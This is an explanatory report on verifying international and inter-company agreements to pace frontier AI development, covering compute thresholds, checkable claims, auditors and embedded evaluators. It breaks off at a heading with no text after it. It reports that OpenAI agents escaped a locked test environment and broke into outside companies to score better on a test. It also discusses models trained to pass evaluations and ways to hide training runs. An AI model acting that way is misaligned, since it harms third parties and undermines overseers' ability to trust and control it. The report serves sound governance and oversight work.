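# Verification tools for international coordination on advanced AI development

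## What verification is and why AI agreements depend on it

Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreed rule, using evidence that does not depend on its word alone. Most experience with it comes from arms control. The New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which American and Russian inspectors could confirm how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate of the United Nations, puts uniquely marked seals on nuclear material and sends inspectors back to check the seals for tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats both as precedents for verifying agreements on AI.

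A few leading companies in the United States and China are building general-purpose AI systems that might escape human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction. Some of these companies, and some people in government, would consider limiting the pace of development, but hardly anyone would accept a limit alone. A state that holds back while others continue may end up at a strategic disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025), so it may refuse to hold back until it can trust its rivals to do the same. A company that could lose customers to its competitors faces much the same problem.

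In computer security terms, the prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party (or its agent) that checks it. A prover can be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a treaty between rivals, each state may have to be both at once. The prover does not want to hand over its models or its military plans, and the verifier may also have something to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons. The test has to contain some of that knowledge, and a prover that saw the questions could coach its model to pass.

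Wasil and colleagues define verification as the ability to detect non-compliance, ideally before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* starts from the ability to attest to facts about how an AI system was built and used, without exposing the system or its owner's trade secrets. An agreement needs both abilities. A party that complies but cannot show it will get no restraint from others in return.

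A check can also raise a false alarm or miss a violation. Suppose inspectors judge what a data centre is doing from its electricity use. If they set the alarm threshold low, an inefficient cooling system may look like a secret AI project and they will accuse an honest party, but if they set it high, they will miss a modest secret project. Baker and colleagues rated each method they studied on its false alarms as well as its effectiveness. They considered only very large projects, partly because sampling and approximate measurement may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

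Detecting violations is separate from punishing them. The IAEA looks for violations and refers apparent cases to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide how to respond. If a prover refuses inspection, nuclear inspectors can presume that the refusal points to a violation.

### Why parties that prefer restraint may still race

Two countries might not pause AI development even if a temporary pause would leave both better off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with illustrative numbers, in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. The table shows the results for one country, and the other's results mirror them.

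| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The figures follow from a few assumptions. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control over AI at 4. The two countries share that control equally if they make the same choice. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. A lone breakout, in which one country secretly leaves the agreement and takes all the control, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to that country.

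If its rival pauses, a government gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the government gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way, so both advance and get 1.0, when they would each get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is malicious or confused, and a promise to pause does not change the payoffs.

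If a country secretly resumes development and its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts too, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the rival, having discovered the cheating, gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by staying paused. A country that expects to be caught therefore does better by keeping the agreement, which gives it 2.5, than by cheating, which gives it 1.0. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the worry that an agreement must be fragile if either side can quit overnight. Because both sides can quit that quickly, a defector has little time to build a lead once the other side notices.

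Monitoring helps only if it detects cheating while a response can still matter. Even with good monitoring, Gan finds that a race remains a stable outcome, because each country will advance if it expects the other to. Gan also assumes that every finding of cheating is true. If a finding is false, the response meant to protect the agreement can end it, because one country restarts development while both were still keeping the pause.

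In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm any military, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Such a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or hand a few people power over their own country. Given these dangers, they argue, a state would not want to build superintelligence if its rival held back, and would build it only out of fear that the rival was doing so. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. Evidence that lowered the 20 percent to below 10 would reverse the decision, and that evidence could fall well short of proof. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification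 can be effective even if it is far from perfect.

The disagreement is about how dangerous a breakout is for the country that attempts it. In Gan's formula, a breakout stops being more attractive than mutual restraint once its probability of causing a catastrophe passes 34 percent, and the example assumes 20 percent. Nobody can measure that probability, and the stability of an agreement depends on what each government believes it to be. If one government privately thinks the danger is slight, it is in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the other thinks. It seems wiser to design the checks for that case.

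### Why computation is the usual place to check

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the outputs are good. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs for users. Both are almost entirely arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in training, so a single chip would need about 300 years to complete a run of that size.

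Developers get round this by running thousands of AI chips together for months, in data centres with heavy power supplies and cooling. By early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues, frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. ("Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.)

Computation, or compute, is one of three main drivers of AI progress. The other two are data and algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a drive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for checking compute instead. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is physical, so outsiders can detect it and governments can restrict it, and inspectors can also count it. It comes from very few suppliers, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced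 AI chips, so a verifier needs the cooperation of fewer parties.

Knowing where chips are does not show how they are being used. Gan points out that an AI company uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. An agreement that bans training stronger models but still allows companies to serve customers needs a way to tell these activities apart inside one building. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a limit set in FLOP can become outdated. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss. Even assuming rapid algorithmic progress and easy dispersal, Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make it possible to verify rules about what data centres compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with a proposal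 to limit algorithmic progress directly by restricting the research itself. Under this proposal, a company such as OpenAI could keep serving its existing models but would have to stop frontier research. Research ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres, though testing them still takes compute.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three groups by the cooperation each requires. National technical means need no consent from the suspected state. A government can use satellites to look for heat from hidden data centres, track electricity use, customs records and large payments, or encourage insiders to come forward. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. Hardware-dependent methods require an agreement with chip makers so that chips report their location or signal a forbidden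 use. Satellite images can't show what software a data centre runs, and a determined builder can hide the site by putting it underground and pumping its heat into a lake. Inspectors learn more, but the state can refuse them entry and may falsify the logs. Chips that report on their use could make inspections far more informative, but some of the technology still needs research, and chips already in circulation lack it.

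These families can partly substitute for one another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often compensate where the ideal technology does not yet exist. What states can verify in a given year therefore depends on both engineering and how much intrusion they will tolerate.

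### How the question became urgent in 2026

For several years, verification was mainly a subject for researchers. The AI company Anthropic brought it into the industry's politics on 4 June 2026, when its research programme, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark disclosed that, as of May, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase. They argued that the trend might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They did not call this inevitable, but they thought it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for and might raise the risk of humans losing control.

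Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow or temporarily pause if the means of verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. One company could pause alone immediately, they wrote, but that would do little beyond changing who is in front.

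"Expect" is a weaker word than "promise", and a commitment that takes effect only once a missing technology exists requires little for now. Still, a leading developer had said that verification was what it needed before it would pause. Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their ingredients have many ordinary uses, and that whoever quietly continued could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a historical example, but warned that such regimes took decades to build. Harack and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same treaty, which is that new ways of verifying missiles, developed towards the end of the Cold War, made agreements possible that had not been realistic before.

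Two events in July added pressure. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a given capability level come into existence in a country or in the world.

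More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a tally that puts the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories wanted verification tools ready in case a slowdown is needed, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People can support that request while disagreeing about how near the danger is.

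The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, responded to Anthropic's June essay by arguing that fears of self-improving AI are overblown. It cited its own research disputing the idea that such software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system. It also noted that three years after a well-known 2023 call for a pause, humanity was still there and US unemployment was 4.3 percent. Those facts count against some earlier forecasts, but they have little bearing on Anthropic's claim that AI is now speeding up AI research.

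The group also argued that, however large the danger, no one could enforce a pause against a large and unwilling power, even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating. Gan's example partly answers this objection, because the penalty there is that the other side starts again, which no court or army has to impose. But that penalty only works between parties who have agreed to be checked. The Internet Governance Project had spent years promoting a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks, and it reported that the obstacle was rival states' refusal to commit to such a body, not uncertainty about what to build.

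## Turning a promise into claims that can be checked

Governments that agree to be checked still have to decide what inspectors will look for. Inspectors cannot test a promise as vague as "We will slow down", so they need claims, which are precise statements about conduct that evidence can support or refute. For example, they could use logs, measurements or witnesses to test the claim "These chips ran only inference in March". Much of the work of drafting a verifiable agreement is replacing promises with claims.

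Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs. Each needs to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are, and whether their hours of use could include a banned run. They don't need to know how each other's models work or who uses them. Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot verification system, calls this arrangement "structured transparency" in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The parties define a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else, including customer data and model weights (the parameters of a trained model).

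### Five commitments and what would support them

The table turns five possible commitments into claims, with illustrative wording. The evidence comes mainly from Scher and Thiergart, Amodo, and a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

| Commitment | Checkable claim | Evidence that would support it | What the prover must keep secret | What would remain unknown |
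|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a threshold | "No training run on our declared chips used more than 10^24 FLOP." | A register of chips, logs of their work, recomputation of a sample, and too few unexplained chip-hours for a banned run | Training code, training data, model weights | Whether undeclared chips exist; whether a smaller run produced a dangerous model |
| Certain chips used only for inference | "These chips ran only inference in March." | Network taps, power readings, connections too slow for large-scale training | Customers' questions and answers, model weights | What the inference was for |
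| No deployment before evaluation | "The model now serving users is the one that passed the agreed tests." | Test results, and proof that the tested and served weights match | Model weights | Whether the tests would catch the danger; how the company used the model before release |
| Limits on automated AI research | "The only AI system doing research on these chips is one that passed the agreed tests." | Checks on which model is running, interviews with researchers, embedded evaluators | Research ideas, unpublished results | How much the system speeds up research; what happens on other computers |
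| Minimum security for model weights | "We keep this model's weights only at these sites, behind the agreed defences." | Site inspections, trial break-ins, records of data leaving the sites | The weights and the details of the defences | Whether someone has already copied the weights |

Under a cap on training, the prover must show that it has not carried out a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart propose that the data centre record what its chips did, the verifier confirm that the records are accurate, and the two sides add up any chip time left unaccounted for. If the total is too small for a banned run, the prover's claim holds, at least for the registered chips.

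Slow connections between chips would support a claim that they are reserved for inference, because training with the algorithms of 2025 required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did. Baker and colleagues add that network taps might confirm that a particular model's weights, or random data, fill most of a cluster's memory, which would leave little room for another job. But a cluster that runs only inference could still be used to design the next model, if the model it runs is good enough at research.

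The evaluation claim depends on the tested model being the same one the prover runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that matching the weights could expose a prover who submits a weaker model for testing. It also warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A company's claim about its evaluation results could therefore be true and well supported even though the model is dangerous.

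Automated research is the hardest of the five to define, partly because it has no agreed unit of measurement. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thought somewhat high. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research but leaves open which research to restrict. Inspectors cannot know what counts as a violation until negotiators decide that.

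Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. METR had seen that evidence, but a rival company deciding whether to slow down would have had to rely on METR's judgement.

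A verifier can inspect security defences but can hardly establish that nobody got past them. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a state that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. A frontier model may also need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training dangerous models, which would make verification depend mostly on the first row of the table.

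### How large a run is too large

A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform at most about 10^19 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they achieve 40 percent of that rate, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

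*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that would outlaw training above a specified total of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues) at 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) at 10^27. The table applies these limits to the example cluster.

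| Proposal | Training banned above | Time the cluster needs to reach it | Share of the cluster's 90-day output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | About 3 days | 3 percent |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | About 29 days | 32 percent |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | About 8 years | Out of reach |

The threshold determines how small a violation the verifier must be able to find. At 10^24, an operator who passes off three days of training as serving customers has broken the agreement, so the verifier has to account for about 97 percent of the cluster's output every quarter. Even that may not be enough, because an operator could hide 2 percent in each of two successive quarters and finish the run in the second. At 10^25, the verifier has to detect about a month of hidden training. At 10^27, it can almost ignore a site of this size and watch for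 much larger ones, since finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 320,000 of these chips.

A higher threshold is easier to verify, but a limit of 10^27 would allow training runs a thousand times larger than a limit of 10^24 would. Scher and colleagues accept the extra checking that a low limit requires because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Someone who rates the danger lower could reasonably prefer a higher limit with less intrusive checks.

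Most of these proposals also set a second, lower threshold, above which training is legal but supervised. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a total the example cluster passes in about 40 minutes, and would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Miotti and colleagues also cap processing speed at 10^19 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least three years, which gives others time to notice it.

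Counting operations requires a rule about numerical precision. Chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An operator could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and argue that each operation counts as only half of a 16-bit operation. Scher and colleagues rule this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

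### Why FLOP is an imperfect measure

A FLOP threshold works only if dangerous models need more computation than the threshold allows, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount they need. Barnett cites estimates that the training computation required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the requirement for a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 in about two years at the slowest and about seven months at the fastest.

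Scher and colleagues set their limit a little below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. They wanted a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has since improved even threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves roughly what 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, which uses up the buffer.

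Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. A treaty body can respond by lowering its threshold, but the rule then covers smaller data centres that are harder to spot. It can also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues propose doing both, which combines the commitment that is easiest to verify, the threshold, with one of the hardest, the restriction on research.

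Developers may also split a training run across many sites. The draft treaty allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, since 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even under favourable assumptions. But 625 such groups contain 10,000 chips. If they could train one model together efficiently, they would match the example cluster, though no group would be large enough to require monitoring. The draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and it restricts research on distributed training. This evasion would then be illegal, but it would still have to be detected. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise them.

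*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) identifies a trend that makes dispersal easier. Companies now widely use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to produce models that reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning requires chips to exchange fewer updates than earlier kinds of training.

Much of a model's ability can also come after pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns general patterns from large amounts of data. A developer can fine-tune an existing model on a narrower task, typically with less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or leave a model unchanged and use more computation for inference, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training*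 (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training but needs only 10^24 with extra inference. All four proposals would allow a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

Existing rules leave this gap open. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari found that neither imposed any obligations on inference. Scher and colleagues would partly close the gap by banning more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. That cap equals 1 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run, so ordinary fine-tuning of a very large model could still fit under it.

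*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do. But a popular chatbot uses enormous amounts of inference on harmless questions, so the total may reflect the number of customers more than the danger. Barnett is somewhat hopeful because dangerous amounts of inference might also require large clusters, which a verifier would already be monitoring. Ansari, however, rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

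Training compute is worth keeping as a measure because an inspector can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and if Barnett is right about deletion, a test on the finished model may come too late. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful first screen that needs to be backed by other rules, which seems right.

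### What starts a pause, what ends it and who decides

If the threshold has to change, someone must have the authority to change it. In the draft treaty, the head of a technical body can change it immediately when delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

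Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objects in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026) that Anthropic's June essay asked what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate, but answered none of these questions. "A pause toward what, exactly?" Hahn asks. He wants to know what alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, would have to achieve before development could resume, how well people would need to understand the inside of these systems, and who would confirm it. Hahn argues that a pause without such exit criteria only defers the problem.

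The criticism of Anthropic's essay is fair, but it applies less to the wider literature. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. These conditions are not yet checkable claims. Two governments could look at the same research and disagree about whether a consensus exists, and since both must agree to lift the restrictions, the more cautious one would keep them in place.

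*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a political test instead. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. Lifland was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in November called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but added that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That condition is a kind of trigger, but the company would judge for itself whether it had been met, and outsiders could not check that judgment.

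If a pause depends on what models can do, someone has to verify that they have reached the specified capability. For example, if the pause begins when a model can carry out AI research unaided, the company closest to that point would know the most about it and have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their limits from the day the treaty takes effect, and they give each state 120 days to bring its larger chip clusters into declared facilities.

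Disputes also need a procedure, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave to others. Under the draft treaty, a state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection of the suspected site, but only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts, with full access to the technical body's information. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that year, though a government that had already decided to race would have little reason to comply.

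## Agreements between companies: auditors, secrets and competition law

AI companies could agree on limits among themselves without waiting for a treaty, but each has reasons to distrust the others. A company that stops training for three months may lose researchers and customers to a rival that carries on. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every company to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks no company could be confident that the others would follow.

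Rival companies have some help that rival governments lack. If they operate in the same country, a court can award damages when one breaks a contract. They may also rent computing from the same cloud providers, and *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that these providers could restrict service during an agreed pause. A government can also demand evidence from all the companies. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, opened an investigation into OpenAI.

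To hold back with confidence, a company needs to know only whether an outsider has tested each rival's latest model, whether the model passed, and whether the rival has actually stopped work during a pause. It should never see a rival's model weights, training methods, customer data or launch plans. Sharing launch plans is also a legal risk, because competitors who discuss release dates may be breaking antitrust law even if they mean well.

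Companies rarely inspect each other directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they concentrated on models already released to the public, perhaps because they feared regulators. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which having one company scrutinize another was among the least popular safety measures, though it still averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the companies gave it 1.2, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

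### One auditor for several companies

Alaga and Schuett propose that when one company finds a dangerous capability in a model, all the leading companies pause related work until they understand the capability. They call this coordinated pausing. They describe four versions and consider the one with a mutual auditor the most promising for now. In that version, each company signs a separate contract with the same independent auditor. Suppose companies A, B and C have all signed, and A is training a new model.

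1. The auditor tests A's model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. It writes the tests with input from all three companies.
2. The model fails if its results cross an agreed danger threshold.
3. A stops training the model and similar ones and does not release them. It also restricts customers' access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
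4. The auditor notifies B and C, whose own contracts oblige them to pause work on similar models.
5. A isolates the failed model and guards it against theft. The auditor investigates why it failed, and A tries to make it safer.
6. Work resumes when the auditor gives permission. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for resuming might be stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause.

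They do not say where to set either threshold. A pause could cost a company billions of dollars, so they want failures to be rare, but a threshold set too high would let dangerous models pass.

B and C can obey the auditor's notice only if they know which of their models count as similar to A's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computation as possible criteria, but A wants to keep these details from its competitors. An auditor with access to all three companies could make the comparison itself and tell B only which of B's projects must stop. This would limit what rivals learn about each other, though B could still guess roughly what kind of model A had built from which projects had to stop.

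Each company could instead hire its own auditor, and every company would pause if any auditor found a failure. Different auditors might find different dangers, and the companies would not have to agree on whom to trust. But the auditors would need to compare confidential details, and they might disagree about what counts as a failure. A company that had fallen behind might also welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. Using a single auditor carries a different risk, because it would give one organisation the power to halt an industry.

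The model a company releases may also differ from the one the auditor tested, as OpenAI's documentation showed for GPT-4. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors ask both versions the same secret questions and compare the patterns of answers. A cloud provider could also compute a hash of each model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. But companies often update models after release, so a match at launch soon goes out of date. They could also train a model specifically to pass the tests, which is harder if the questions stay private.

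The contract itself may not stop a company that badly wants to leave. Courts in many countries are reluctant to force a party to do what it promised, and usually make it pay damages instead. A penalty of $100 million would not deter a company that expected to earn $1 billion by launching early. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest large penalties tied to revenue. Contracts also would not bind a company that never signed, and Alaga and Schuett warn that one such developer might be enough to cause severe harm.

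A pause could also cause problems when it ends. If companies have spent it refining their algorithms on small models, they may combine the improvements with full computing power and produce a sudden jump in ability. Alaga and Schuett want the restrictions to slow this research too, so an auditor would also have to check what researchers are working on.

In 2023 they thought only one organisation could serve as a mutual auditor: ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR was wary of being called an auditor, and said in a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

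Any mutual auditor would also attract thieves, since it would hold several companies' secrets with a fraction of their security budgets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. The theft of an unreleased model, or of a description of how a company trained it, would be much more serious.

### Evaluators inside the company

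A test shows what a model can do when the auditor receives it, but not how the company trained it or whether the company stopped training during a pause. On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside assessors lasting access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of development, and said Anthropic would take it at once, whatever its competitors did.

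Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, and to have outsiders confirm that they were, while training continued. The essay's second step was for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

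Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR saw more than the public did, because Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). However, this kind of review starts from an argument the company has written, whereas an embedded evaluator can look for what the company left out.

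Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked.

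In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, discussed earlier in connection with automated research, was an early practical test of the publication terms. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, but METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk and added a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

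These terms would work better for narrow factual claims than for matters of judgement. A trusted evaluator can tell rivals whether Anthropic has stopped a particular training run without revealing how the run worked. Estimating how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research requires judgement. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. Companies that want to rely on embedded evaluators would do well to agree on narrow factual claims first.

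Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

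Gyges wrote this a month before the METR team started, and the right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still stands, though it may matter less to a rival company than to the public. If Anthropic expelled its evaluators, competitors would probably learn of it quickly and could abandon their own restraint. A company that slowly withheld documents would be more worrying, because evaluators might not know what they were missing. Amodei has asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists them among five principles for legislation.

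Evaluators have another conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in that company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but a small specialist firm might not be, and it would know that a harsh report could lose it the next contract.

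### The White House Accord

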